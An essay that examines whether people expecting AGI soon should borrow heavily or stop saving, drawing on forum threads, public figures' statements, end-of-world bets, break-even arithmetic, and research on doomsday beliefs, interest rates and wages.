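# Taking on debt or neglecting loans because AGI is expected to make money moot

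## The claim that AGI will make debts irrelevant, and who acts on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. People who expect it within a few years have what AI researchers call short timelines. Some of them conclude that they will never really have to repay a loan that falls due after AGI arrives. If they are right, it makes sense to borrow now, and there is little point in rushing to pay off a student loan or saving for old age.

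Two different predictions support the claim that AGI will make debts irrelevant. Either AI kills everyone and nobody is left to collect, or it makes goods so cheap, or incomes so high, that repaying costs the borrower next to nothing. People often state the two together. According to an Effective Altruism Forum post, *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, advanced AI might kill everyone or make everyone extremely wealthy, and savings would not matter in either case. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* uses the same two outcomes to argue that a family should take a trip to Italy now. If AGI goes well, the money saved by postponing the trip will add relatively little to a much richer life in 2040, and if it goes badly, there will be no tourists. It adds that none of this justifies maxing out one's credit cards.

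Predictions of doom and abundance have different implications for debt. Doom would leave neither borrower nor lender. Under abundance, the borrower would still owe the money, and repaying it would be trivial only if some of the new wealth reached them. People who say that money will stop mattering often mean something narrower than that debts will disappear. A commenter under the LessWrong essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* explained that the phrase means saving now to spend after AGI is a bad strategy, not that the economy will have no money. *Thoughts on the eve of AGI* (2025) credits a similar argument to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasts of very fast AI progress. As described there, he argues that either an AGI-run command economy will replace markets, or wealth will grow so much that a larger nest egg would hardly make its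 owner happier. This argument is about the value of extra money to someone who already has plenty, and doesn't imply that someone with little will be free of their debts.

### Four kinds of behavior

Discussions of the subject treat several behaviors as one, though they carry very different risks. Someone who borrows money and spends it on consumption has nothing left to sell if the debt still has to be repaid. A borrower who pays only the minimum keeps to the contract but carries the balance for longer and pays more interest in total. A borrower who stops paying breaks the contract, and after a set period of missed payments the loan enters default, a legal status that allows forced collection.

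A person who stops paying into a 401(k), the tax-advantaged retirement account that US employers offer, takes on no debt and can start again next month. If AGI fails to arrive, ten years without saving would leave them poorer than they would have been, but ten years of borrowing and spending would leave them in debt, with interest to pay. Nearly everyone who has publicly acted on short timelines has stopped saving, while heavy borrowing has mostly been talked about rather than done.

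### The idea on forums

The idea is older than today's AI. It came up on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, was still called the Singularity Institute. (The Singularity is the point at which machine intelligence transforms the world, in some versions beyond prediction.) In *What hardcore singularity believers should consider doing*, one commenter admitted struggling with an "uncomfortable implication" of the belief, that maybe they should take on "as much long-term, fixed dollar debt" as possible.

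A reply turned this into a plan to open fifty credit cards in one day, run up debt for a few years, and give the card companies a temporary address and phone number. Half the money would go into high-yield investments, for a chance of paying it all back, and the other half would go to travel and learning useful skills. The same commenter listed the drawbacks (no mortgage, difficulty renting, cars only for cash, some jobs out of reach, possibly the loss of one's peace of mind) and judged that a free $50,000 or so was worth them. It is hard to tell how serious this was. The plan barely depends on the Singularity, because the gain comes from dodging the card companies and would be the same if AI went nowhere. Another participant seems to have taken the first commenter's hesitation as a sign of being less confident in a world-changing Singularity than one likes to think.

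Fox (2011), in *Planning for the End of the Era*, tried to explain why believers disagreed about what to do with their money. Those who expected steadily accelerating growth wanted to buy technology stocks before everyone else did. Those who expected a sudden intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself far past human level, thought nobody would care much about a pension afterwards, whether the outcome was good or bad. Fox, then a research associate of the Singularity Institute, reported that its employees had no retirement savings plan and spent their time improving the odds of a good outcome. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of abundance, meanwhile ran a hedge fund. Since such forecasts can justify either investing or not saving, they give little guidance by themselves.

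By 2019, some people were applying the same reasoning to climate change. Mike Pearl's article in The Outline, *If a climate apocalypse is imminent, should we bother paying our debts?*, describes one Twitter user who said a new climate report had inspired them not to repay $50,000 of student loans, and another who felt better about her credit card debt because she thought everyone would soon be dead. Pearl asked Joseph Tainter, an anthropologist who studies the collapse of societies, whether such people might set off a debt crisis. Tainter doubted it, saying that by the time enough people believe the end is near, it will be too late to borrow. The economist Dean Baker pointed out that a real rush to borrow would send interest rates soaring, which had not happened.

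Pearl told the debtors that they had misread the forecast. The United Nations report behind the jokes had given a deadline for cutting emissions, and people had taken it for the date the world would end. Debts would still be collected in a much worse world. The parallel with AI is limited, since some people who work full time on AI risk do forecast extinction within years, and the climate scientists Pearl cited did not. But the distinction between a catastrophe and the end of the world still applies to AI, because debts can survive a great deal of upheaval.

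The fullest exchange about borrowing comes from a LessWrong thread, *How to plan for a radically uncertain future?*, which seems to date from 2022. After playing with the image generator Stable Diffusion, the original poster realized that all of their long-term plans assumed a world much like the present one. They owned suburban property and paid the maximum into a 401(k), but put the chance that the account would matter by retirement at under 1%. They leaned toward neither doom nor utopia, and were sure only that the status quo would not last.

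Some replies describe actual changes in behavior. One participant had left a comfortable machine-learning job for AI safety research at much lower pay, stopped paying into a 401(k), and bought a rural home near relatives, stocking it with food, fuel, a generator and solar panels. Someone who replied to that participant was also stopping 401(k) contributions and planning a well-stocked rural estate. Both were still providing for the future instead of spending lavishly, but they had moved that provision from financial accounts into things they could use directly.

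Another participant, who also did not count on a 401(k), called it very important not to have any debts. A commenter answered that if retirement accounts and shares ever became worthless, debts would probably stop mattering too. On that reasoning, a person might do well to borrow as much as possible and either buy physical goods or hold the cash in case of a sudden change.

The reply raised two objections. The first was that anyone tempted should work out the expected value, including the pain of heavy debt if property rights and money last longer than predicted. The second was that there are few futures in which financial assets become worthless but physical goods stay secure in their owner's hands. The second objection seems to me more damaging to plans of this kind, because largely the same institutions enforce loans and protect a house full of supplies. The skeptic did allow that someone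 very confident of an early collapse might consider high debt, but advised spending the money on experiences and abilities, such as study, travel and friends. Nobody in the exchange reported having borrowed anything.

Four years later, with AI far more capable, the mood was if anything more cautious. In *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* (2026), the LessWrong user Annapurna asked on November 18 whether anyone had stopped saving, cut their working hours or started on a bucket list before superintelligence arrives. The first two replies were both against it. StanislavKrym argued that if the world is heading toward a permanent underclass, people who expect this have a reason to stay out of it and no reason to run down their savings. StanislavKrym added that people need to rush a bucket list only if superintelligence is about to take away one of the opportunities on it.

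The other respondent, Ustice, was being more careful with money than before, to get through a strange period. Ustice had lived through the Y2K panic, when engineers prevented a computer failure that many had feared, and hoped for something similar with AGI. Someone who sees an 80% chance of being dead in two years, Ustice wrote, still needs a plan for the other 20%, because they would have a whole life ahead of them. This is easy to miss when one thinks only about which outcome is likelier. The person would not be alive to benefit from the loan vanishing, but if they survived, they would live for decades with whatever finances they had arranged.

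### Musk, Soares and other public figures

Elon Musk, the most prominent person to tell others not to save, argues that abundance will make savings unnecessary. "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years," he said on a podcast in January 2026. "It won't matter." *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his prediction that by 2030 AI would surpass the intelligence of all humans combined. He expects everyone to have an income that covers whatever they want and, within five years, better medical care than anyone can get now, regardless of their savings. He called himself more optimistic than most.

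Musk was talking about saving and did not recommend debt. He is the richest man in the world and loses nothing if the forecast is wrong. His listeners have less money to fall back on. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55% of American adults had three months of expenses set aside, and fewer than half could cover a $2,000 expense from savings.

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, follows a similar practice but makes the opposite forecast. Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and believes that superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly end human life. He told a podcast that autumn that he does not save for retirement and has not contributed for a decade to the 401(k) he still has from his time at Google (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in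 a decade*). Asked about the odds, he put the chance "that we don't have a decade" at more than 50%.

His example is weaker than the headline makes it look. Soares left Google in 2014, and former employees generally can't keep paying into an old employer's plan, so it would be unremarkable if he had stopped contributing to his Google account. More importantly, he and his co-author, Yudkowsky, confirm in *What does it do to your daily life*, on their book's website, that neither of them puts money into a 401(k), but explain that their investments and other outside factors would leave them financially fine if they retired tomorrow and the world lasted into their old age. They say that whether they use a 401(k) therefore "isn't very informative". A reader without investments who followed their example by not contributing to a 401(k) would lack that protection if Soares and Yudkowsky turned out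 to be wrong.

Soares and Yudkowsky, two of the people most convinced of AI doom, also reject the idea that they should borrow heavily because of that belief. Critics ask why, if they are so confident, they don't take out giant thirty-year loans that they will never have to repay. Soares and Yudkowsky answer that no bank would underwrite such a loan if they described it honestly, because they would spend the money on warning the world or on luxury and would expect to die before repaying it. They refuse to invent a business idea to get around this. Their objection would be weaker for credit that a bank offers without asking about the borrower's view of the future, such as a credit card.

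Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) reported that Dan Hendrycks, then in his late twenties and the director of the Center for AI Safety, wanted to be financially prepared for an AI-enabled armed conflict or some other disaster. That is a reason to keep savings easily accessible, rather than locked in an account until old age, and to avoid large debts.

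### How often belief changes behavior

All of this evidence is anecdotal and comes from people who chose to speak up. There is better evidence on whether people who expect the world to end handle their money differently, but it comes from religion and the Cold War.

The extreme cases come from religious history. Many followers of William Miller, who predicted that the world would end on October 22, 1844, sold their possessions beforehand. Fox remarks that this made no sense, since the money would be as useless as the possessions. Economists were able to run a proper test with a modern prophecy. Harold Camping, a Christian radio host in California, announced that the Rapture would come on May 21, 2011. He said the saved would rise to heaven and everyone else would suffer five months of horror before the final destruction. His followers said they believed money would be useless after May 21.

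For *The Economics of Faith* (2012), Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues set up a table outside Camping's Bible study on two Sundays in the weeks before his predicted Judgment Day. They got usable answers from 23 of his followers. For comparison, they recruited 29 Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect a Judgment Day but do not claim to know when. Each person saw a picture of fifty balls marked with sums from $1 to $500 and circled every sum they would rather have in four weeks than $5 that day. The smallest circled sum was that person's cutoff.

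Coin flips then decided whether the choice would count, with a 50% chance for some participants and 6% for others. If it counted, the researchers drew a ball to set a sum. Participants who had circled that sum got a check for it dated four weeks ahead, and the rest got $5 immediately. Since the draw set the amount, participants couldn't gain by overstating or understating their real cutoff.

The Adventists behaved like ordinary subjects in such experiments, with a median cutoff of $7. All but one of Camping's followers had a cutoff of $500, the top of the scale, and the exception asked for $200. They turned down up to $500 next month for $5 now. The same preference should have made them willing to borrow $5 and promise to repay $500.

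Augenblick and colleagues inferred beliefs from the cutoffs using the equation 5 = *d* × *p* × *V*, where *p* is the chance that the world goes on, *V* is the cutoff and *d* is the discount factor a person applies to any payment a month away. The Adventists' median gives *d* = 5/7, or about 0.71. With *V* at $500, *p* is about 1.4%, so the typical follower was at least 98.6% sure of the Rapture. Raising the chance that the choice would count from 6% to 50% made no detectable difference. Followers were sincere outside the experiment too. The press reported believers spending down their bank accounts and closing businesses, and several participants told the researchers that they were making similar decisions.

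So belief can determine what people do with money, at least when they are nearly certain of an event and expect it within weeks. But the experiment had a tiny sample and small stakes, and about half of those who read the consent form declined to take part. Some people in both groups refused because the task seemed too much like gambling, or like work on the Sabbath, so the experiment probably missed some of the strictest believers. Few people with short AGI timelines are as certain as Camping's followers were. For someone with no time preference and a 50% belief in the prophecy, the same reasoning gives a cutoff of only $10. The Adventists may be a closer match for people with short timelines. On average they gave Judgment Day about a 40% chance of coming within their lifetimes, and they still valued money they would receive the next month.

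When the predicted hour passed on May 21, followers on an online message board proposed a corrected time, then another, each close enough to the original that they could still believe the theory, until Camping announced on May 23 that a "spiritual judgment" had taken place. A borrower who revised the predicted date of AGI in the same way would keep finding reasons not to repay.

Far more people have believed, though less firmly, that nuclear war was coming. The economist Joel Slemrod suspected that fear of it had lowered saving in the United States, because people who expect a shorter future have less reason to save. In *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982), he found a large and statistically significant effect on private saving, but did not consider the tests conclusive. He developed the work in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), using several measures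 of the perceived threat, including the Doomsday Clock, on which a group of atomic scientists shows how close they think the world is to catastrophe.

*Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1990) found a similar pattern across nineteen OECD countries in 1981–84. A 10 percent increase in the share of the population that thought a world war likely was associated with a net private saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower, holding other determinants of saving constant. That is a very large effect, and with only nineteen countries, some unmeasured national difference could easily account for part of it.

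The study of individuals is more persuasive. Russett and Slemrod, in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. The more a person feared nuclear war, the less likely they were to be a saver rather than a dissaver, someone who spends more than their income by drawing down savings or borrowing. The relationship held after controls for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. This is the closest Cold War research comes to measuring debt, but it does not separate borrowing from drawing down savings. A survey of this kind also cannot rule out that another trait makes people both fearful and bad at saving.

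## Borrowing as a bet that repayment will never matter

Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect if they're right, because there will be no one left to pay them and nothing to buy. *Loans are bets on doom* describes the usual way around this, in which the skeptic gives the believer $100 today and the believer pays back $200 in ten years if the world is still there. The essay also counts a utopia where money has no use as "doom", since the later payment would cost the believer nothing there either.

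This bet has the cash flows of a loan that doubles in ten years, which works out to an interest rate of 2^(1/10) − 1, or about 7.18%, a year. The principal and all the interest fall due on the last day, which makes it a balloon loan. The skeptic also takes on a lender's risk, because a believer who spends the $100 may have nothing to repay with. If the borrower defaults halfway through, a balloon lender has recovered nothing, whereas an ordinary lender has recovered some of the money. That is why most balloon loans are mortgages on land. Fewer banks offer balloon loans now, after the part these loans played in the 2008 financial crisis.

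### Caplan's two bets

The economist Bryan Caplan made a bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky in January 2017. Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still on the Earth's surface. He saw it mainly as a bet that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which he could have doubled his money without the bet. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how this differed from any other loan, and suggested that the real purpose was to put two public figures on record.

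The bet is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believed, since he said it did not necessarily express a strong view. He had just lost two bets of several thousand dollars each while Caplan kept winning, so he proposed this one, half in jest, to put Caplan's luck on the side of human survival.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet. He paid Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, $250, and Colbourn will owe him $500 plus inflation if the world survives to the same date in 2030. Because the bet runs for less than four years, this amounts to a real interest rate of more than 19% a year.

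Colbourn had already agreed to a larger bet on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024. The other party sent €10,000 to PauseAI, and Colbourn owes €20,000 plus inflation if he is alive at the end of 2027. Commenters told him that an ordinary loan would be cheaper. He replied that banks had turned him down because he had no steady income, and that he wanted to show publicly how serious he was. He also thought the money would do far more good at PauseAI in 2024 than later. Someone who only wanted to live more comfortably for a few years would not have these reasons to accept such terms.

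Caplan writes that "AI doomers", his term for people who expect AI to kill everyone, would obviously borrow massively to enjoy their last years if they took their own view seriously. He has never met one who claimed to be doing so. Whether he is right depends on how likely they think doom is, what the loan costs and how much they would enjoy the money.

### The break-even probability

Suppose someone borrows $1 at interest rate *r*, spends it, and owes (1 + *r*)^*T* after *T* years. Let *p* be the borrower's moot probability, the chance they give to doom or abundance arriving before the debt falls due. They expect to make a repayment that matters to them with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)(1 + *r*)^*T*. Dividing by (1 + *i*)^*T*, where *i* is the rate on safe savings, converts this into today's money. The loan breaks even when the result equals the dollar borrowed:

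(1 − *p*) × ((1 + *r*)/(1 + *i*))^*T* = 1, which gives *p* = 1 − ((1 + *i*)/(1 + *r*))^*T*

With safe savings at 4%, the loan of $100 against $200 in ten years has a break-even probability of 1 − 1.48/2, or about 26%. For credit card debt at 22%, the break-even probability would be about 55% if the lender let the debt compound for five years. The 4% is a round number for illustration. EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) reported a ten-year Treasury yield of 5.07% in early December, and at that rate the break-even probability for the ten-year loan falls to about 18%.

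If the borrower thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, given that it has not already arrived, the length of the loan does not affect the calculation. The ten-year loan then requires an annual chance of AGI of about 3%, and the card debt requires nearly 15%.

People with savings can make the same bet more cheaply by spending their own money. They give up 4% a year on what they spend instead of paying 7.18% on a loan, and they owe nothing if they are wrong. So it makes sense that believers stop saving long before they start borrowing.

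Most consumer loans are also worse bets than a balloon loan, because the borrower repays them in monthly installments. On $20,000 at 12% over five years, the payment is about $445 a month. After three years the borrower has paid about $16,000, and if AGI arrives then, the borrower escapes only the remaining $10,700. If AGI comes either at that point or not at all during the loan, the break-even probability is about 46%, compared with 33% for a balloon loan at the same rate.

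### How much a believer should borrow

The formula treats every dollar as equally valuable, but a dollar spent on top of a comfortable income brings less pleasure than the dollar given up when money is short. A simple example with two periods shows how much this matters. A person earns *y* in each period and can borrow an amount *b* in the first, repaying 1.5*b* in the second unless AGI has made money moot. Their satisfaction is the logarithm of what they spend, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. They choose *b* to maximize

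ln(*y* + *b*) + (1 − *p*) ln(*y* − 1.5*b*)

The best loan is *b* = *y* × (1 − 1.5(1 − *p*)) / (1.5(2 − *p*)), which is positive only when *p* is above one third.

| Moot probability | Best loan, as a share of *y* | Spending left if the debt is due, as a share of *y* | Value of the chance to borrow, as a rise in first-period spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 83% | 1.4% |
| 70% | 28% | 58% | 9% |
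| 90% | 52% | 23% | 31% |

At 50% the loan is small and brings little benefit. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum reached a similar result for someone with $5 million to spend over fifty years and a 50% chance of the world ending in five. Even with interest rates at zero, the best plan would be to spend $182,000 a year for the first five years and $91,000 a year afterwards. The gain in expected satisfaction over spending a steady $100,000 a year would be tiny.

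If there is a 90% chance that the debt never falls due, Caplan has a point. The chance to borrow is then worth almost a third of a period's spending, and a person who turns it down needs some other reason. But in the remaining 10% of cases, the borrower must live on less than a quarter of their income.

The answer also depends on pay, because AI that falls short of AGI could cut wages while leaving debts in force. If pay would halve in the world where repayment is due, the 50% believer should *save* 11% of *y* instead of borrowing 11%. (This assumes that savings grow by the same factor of 1.5. If savings earned nothing, the 50% believer should neither save nor borrow.) The 90% believer should still borrow, but only 21% of *y*.

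The example is simplified to have one repayment date, no bankruptcy and no lender who might refuse. It also assumes that only the spender enjoys the spending and that the debt makes no difference to life after AGI. The last assumption is certain to hold under doom but not under abundance.

### Objections to making the bet

Zvi Mowshowitz takes AI risk very seriously, but in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* he answers "mostly no" to whether people should take on a lot of debt, with an exception for mortgages. He asks what a borrower whose loan falls due in 2033 intends to do if the world hasn't ended by then. A borrower who means to repay has to prepare now, and so hasn't gained much money to spend.

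Mowshowitz is right about anyone who wants to be sure of repaying. To have $200 in ten years from savings at 4%, the borrower must put away $135 today, which is more than the $100 they borrowed. The loan increases present spending only if they count on future income to repay it, or don't mean to repay. His objection is weaker for someone with secure future earnings, who can bring spending forward, but a person who expects AI to transform the economy has less reason than most to think their earnings are secure.

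Mowshowitz also doubts that spending the money would make borrowers much happier. He writes that living as if there were no tomorrow can be fun for a day or perhaps a month, but not for years, and that even the shortest timelines he has seen are long enough for the debt to become a problem. In his other essay on the subject, *On AI and Interest Rates*, he adds that available cash could become extremely valuable during rapid change. That is a reason for people who expect AGI to keep their capacity to borrow in reserve.

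A borrower can be right about AGI and still lose the bet if AGI arrives a year after the loan falls due. In Mowshowitz's summary, AGI seems inevitable to Yudkowsky by 2050 unless civilization collapses, and he thinks it will almost certainly kill everyone, but he has little confidence about when it will arrive. If the probability is spread evenly over the 24 years from 2027 to 2050, even a borrower who accepts this view should expect only about a 21% chance of AGI within five years, far below the 55% that the card debt requires. The chance within ten years is about 42%, which exceeds the 26% required for the ten-year balloon loan.

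Overconfidence is also harmful. In the two-period example, suppose a person borrows 52% of *y* because they believe *p* is 90%, when the evidence supports only 50%. This reduces their expected satisfaction as much as cutting their present spending by 28% would. Someone who borrows nothing when *p* is 50% misses a gain of 1.4%.

Another objection is that lenders would refuse if they knew the plan. Soares and Yudkowsky will not lie to a bank to get a thirty-year loan. They suspect that the people who recommend such schemes have never considered whether they would take these bets if they held the same beliefs. Their answer applies to a huge loan that the borrower could never repay, but it doesn't settle the case of a borrower who could repay out of wages and would do so if the world went on.

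A participant on the Effective Altruism Forum encouraged people to ask those with extreme views whether they were taking out loans to fund work on AI risk. The participant wrote that such loans made sense for people who expected extinction to come before they had paid all the interest. Someone replied, "Fraud is bad." Another participant disagreed that this was fraud, because nobody had proposed taking loans that the borrower did not intend to repay, or could not repay, if extinction did not happen. On this view, extinction implicitly cancels every contract, and there is no shame in leaving a debt unpaid for that reason.

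The person who had raised fraud answered that a borrower who spends the money also loses the means to repay it. People can borrow a little against future wages, but they can also declare bankruptcy, so the lender has little assurance. The original proposer said that fraud requires deceiving the lender and that people should generally repay, but added that not repaying would be fine if the benefits were large enough. A borrower who planned on that from the start would find the charge of fraud hard to answer. Whether the loan is dishonest depends on whether the borrower intends to repay, and could, if their private forecast of AGI fails, not on the forecast itself.

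Loans that pass this test tend to be small. Daniel Kokotajlo said in the same exchange that, because of his forecasts, his family had not paid off its student loans and had financed a car over the longest available term when they could have paid cash. He hadn't looked for more ambitious ways to borrow, but would accept a $10,000 low-interest loan if he didn't have to seek it out. This falls short of the massive borrowing that Caplan demands, but it is about what the arithmetic supports for a confident believer who can borrow cheaply.

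### What interest rates reveal about expectations

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in January 2023 that if many people expected AGI, real interest rates should rise. People who expect to be dead or very rich have reason to borrow and little reason to save, which leaves less money to lend. In the standard equation they use, the real rate equals *ρ* + *σg*, where *ρ* is how heavily people discount the future, including their chance of dying, *g* is the economy's growth rate, and *σ* measures how much people want to keep their spending even over time. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, a jump in growth from 2% to 30% a year would raise the real rate from 3% to 31%.

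Actual rates were far below that. The thirty-year real rate in the United States ended 2022 at 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong, in which case philanthropists could borrow cheaply to do good immediately. They had much better evidence that rates follow growth than that rates follow extinction risk. They found almost no direct data on the effect of extinction risk, so they cited evidence about individuals. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more, and people who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

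Yudkowsky replied that traders have no incentive to make prices reflect the risk of doom. A trader who bets on doom will be dead before the profit arrives if right, and embarrassed and perhaps fired if wrong. Another response on the forum argued that investors who expect doom can act on that belief only by spending more, and that tens of millions of people would have to do so before interest rates moved. Low rates would then reflect what ordinary savers believe and be little evidence of what the best-informed investors believe. These replies seem to be strong objections to treating low rates as proof that AGI is far off. They don't show that a loan is a bad bet for an individual, who receives the money at the start.

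Economists have also questioned whether expecting AGI makes people save less. In Caleb Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), a household's wealth determines its share of AI labor once AI can do the work, so people save more to get a larger share. Interest rates still rise in this model, because lenders want compensation for giving up capital that would have increased their share. Heavy debt would be the wrong preparation for a household in that position. Maresca's later model, in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), allows for differences between households, and in it the safe interest rate falls to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%.

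*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) measured how US Treasury yields changed around 15 major AI model releases from five companies in 2023 and 2024. From fifteen trading days before each release to fifteen after, yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average. The fall was statistically significant for longer-dated bonds, assuming the release dates were as good as random.

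On the simple theory, expecting either doom or "bliss" (growth so fast that scarcity disappears) should raise yields, because an extra dollar is worthless after either one. This also means that bond prices can't show which of the two investors expect. Yields fell after a typical release, which is the opposite of what a borrower betting on AGI would hope to find. The fall implies that investors lowered their estimate of the annual chance of doom or bliss by about 0.13 percentage points, expected slower growth, or did some of both.

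The result has held up only in part. In a revision of July 2026, retitled *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi extended the sample to 30 release dates through December 2025. Yields again fell, mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the overall fall was statistically significant over their shorter window but not their longer one. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) added models whose weights anyone can download. It found that yields rose by roughly 0.10 percentage points around the typical release of such a model, and that the cumulative effect of all releases was hard to distinguish from zero.

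Falling yields can also be explained without pessimism about growth. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung and Paron question whether falling yields mean investors expect less from AI. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary of their work, good news about AI may improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi do not think they can distinguish between the explanations with their own data.

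Meanwhile, the ten-year real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.91% on December 2, 2026. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, linked the rise to heavy bond sales by AI companies and governments. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits, because long-term yields barely moved when AI stocks fell sharply in early November. Neither explanation requires savers to expect doom or abundance. For someone considering a new loan, the general level of rates matters less than the gap between the loan's interest rate and the return on safe savings, because the break-even probability depends on that gap and on the loan's term.

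## What happens to borrowers if money keeps its value

The break-even calculation combines doom and abundance into one probability and treats every other outcome as a single case in which the debt comes due. But how much the debt harms the borrower in that case depends heavily on how AI has affected their income by then.

### Five outcomes for an existing debt

Human extinction is the only outcome certain to end a debt. Even after a disaster that killed a tenth of the population, banks would still have their records and courts would probably still enforce contracts.

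Debts might also lapse if money disappeared. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines superintelligences so well aligned that they rule like benevolent gods and remove inequalities of wealth, either at once or after letting the rich enjoy their position for a generation or two. He isn't optimistic about this, because companies would have to tell their AIs to follow the AIs' own moral judgment, and it is always in a company's interest to have its AI obey the company. The gradual version would also help debtors less, because a loan is the lender's property, and a transition that spared the property of the rich for a generation would presumably spare their loans too.

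If the economy grows very fast while property rights and contracts remain in force, the courts that protect shares in AI companies will also enforce loans. Repayment would be easy only for borrowers whose income had kept up with the economy, whether from investments, well-paid work or public support.

Automation could also take away a borrower's wage before any public support arrives, and the next payment would still be due. The earlier two-period example, in which pay halves, is a mild version of this. A government might suspend collection, as the United States did with student loans during the pandemic, but that suspension left the balances in place. According to Blake (2026), in *Trump admin plans to hire student loan debt collectors*, more than 9 million borrowers are now in default on about $234 billion, and the government is preparing to bring back the private collectors it dismissed.

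If AGI comes late or changes little, the borrower still has a wage to pay from but owes more. Someone who owes $30,000 at 6% simple interest and pays nothing for five years will owe $39,000. The Gilmer Mirror's *Collections are coming for millions of student loans in default* (2026) describes a New York lawyer, Timothy Varro, who borrowed roughly $120,000 for his studies. He has made payments for ten years without covering the interest, and now owes $375,000.

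Debt does the most harm if people lose their wages or AGI arrives late, and the argument that AGI makes debts irrelevant leaves out both outcomes. *Thoughts on the eve of AGI*, written by a student, sorts possible futures by whether personal choices would matter in them. The student saw no way to prepare for AI escaping control or for one group using it to take power. The remaining possibilities were extreme inequality, in which labor is worthless but capital is not, and a future with weak AI or none. The student thought that preparing for extreme inequality would also prepare people for the other.

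### Whether money will matter after AGI

The writer L Rudolf L thinks capital will matter more after AGI. In Alexander's summary, AI will do all the work, including founding companies, so nobody will be able to rise by working. Everyone will have equally good AI investment advisers and earn about the same return, so each person's share of total wealth will stay roughly what it was when AI took over. Redistribution may also weaken. Rich countries have looked after their citizens partly because a strong economy needed educated and fairly free workers, and AI removes that need. On this view, people who enter the transition with more debt than assets will have no wages to help them catch up, though a basic income might still keep them comfortable.

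Alexander doubts that inequality would freeze in this way. He thinks it fairly likely that governments would keep control and that voters would tax enormous idle fortunes. He also points out that extreme returns could make ordinary savers rich. If investments multiplied a thousandfold in a year, someone with a basic income of $50,000 who invested half of it would have $25 million a year later.

That sum would pay off almost any personal loan, but only if the basic income exists, creditors don't take it first, and the loan has a fixed rate. If the interest rate followed the return on capital, a $20,000 debt would grow to $20 million over the same year. Alexander suggests that people who expect growth on this scale should own stocks rather than bonds, because a bond pays a fixed sum. A borrower with a fixed-rate loan owes a fixed sum, as a bond issuer does, so fast growth should help them.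 But it helps far more if they used the money to buy an asset that grows than if they spent it on a holiday.

Daniel Kokotajlo's argument that extra wealth will add little to anyone's life assumes a very rich future. He suggests that a person who owned a whole planet could do little that the owner of half a planet couldn't. According to *Thoughts on the eve of AGI*, he concludes that people should try to influence AGI now, while less money is being spent to influence it. This is a good argument against hoarding, but it doesn't address the important question for debtors, which is how soon income from AI would reach people who own nothing.

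Wages might not be enough to live on by then. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research group Epoch AI, defines AGI as technology that can replace human workers in every task. He starts from a standard formula for an economy's output, *Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b*, where *L* is labor, *K* is physical capital such as factories and roads, and *A* is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds:

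wage = *a* × *A* × *L*^(*a* − 1) × *K*^*b*

Since *a* is less than 1, adding labor lowers the wage unless technology or capital grows as well. AI workers count as labor, and companies can probably add computer chips much faster than they can add railways. If *a* is 0.6 and AI multiplies the labor supply by ten while nothing else changes, the wage falls by about 60%. Technology would have to become about 2.5 times as productive to prevent that.

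Barnett thinks technology could plausibly advance that fast, which would keep wages up for many years after AGI spreads. In the long run, he expects progress to slow as it nears physical limits, while land and energy remain scarce. When humans do all the work, wages can't stay below subsistence, because starvation would shrink the workforce until wages rose again. With AGI, wages can fall to the cost of running an AI, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person. Economists often reply that humans will keep a comparative advantage in something, so some tasks will still be worth leaving to them. Barnett accepts this, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that those tasks will pay enough to buy food.

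He guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He stresses that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity, though a borrower without investments can't count on dividends. Twenty years is longer than almost any car loan but shorter than a new thirty-year mortgage. A borrower can also lose a job to AI long before wages in general collapse, so the estimate understates the risk to any one person.

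### Prices, pay and interest rates

A loan contract fixes the debt in money, whatever happens to prices. Inflation makes the debt easier to repay if the borrower's pay rises too. If prices and pay fall together, the same debt takes a larger share of income. People who expect AI to make goods very cheap are predicting falling prices, which help a borrower only if their income holds up.

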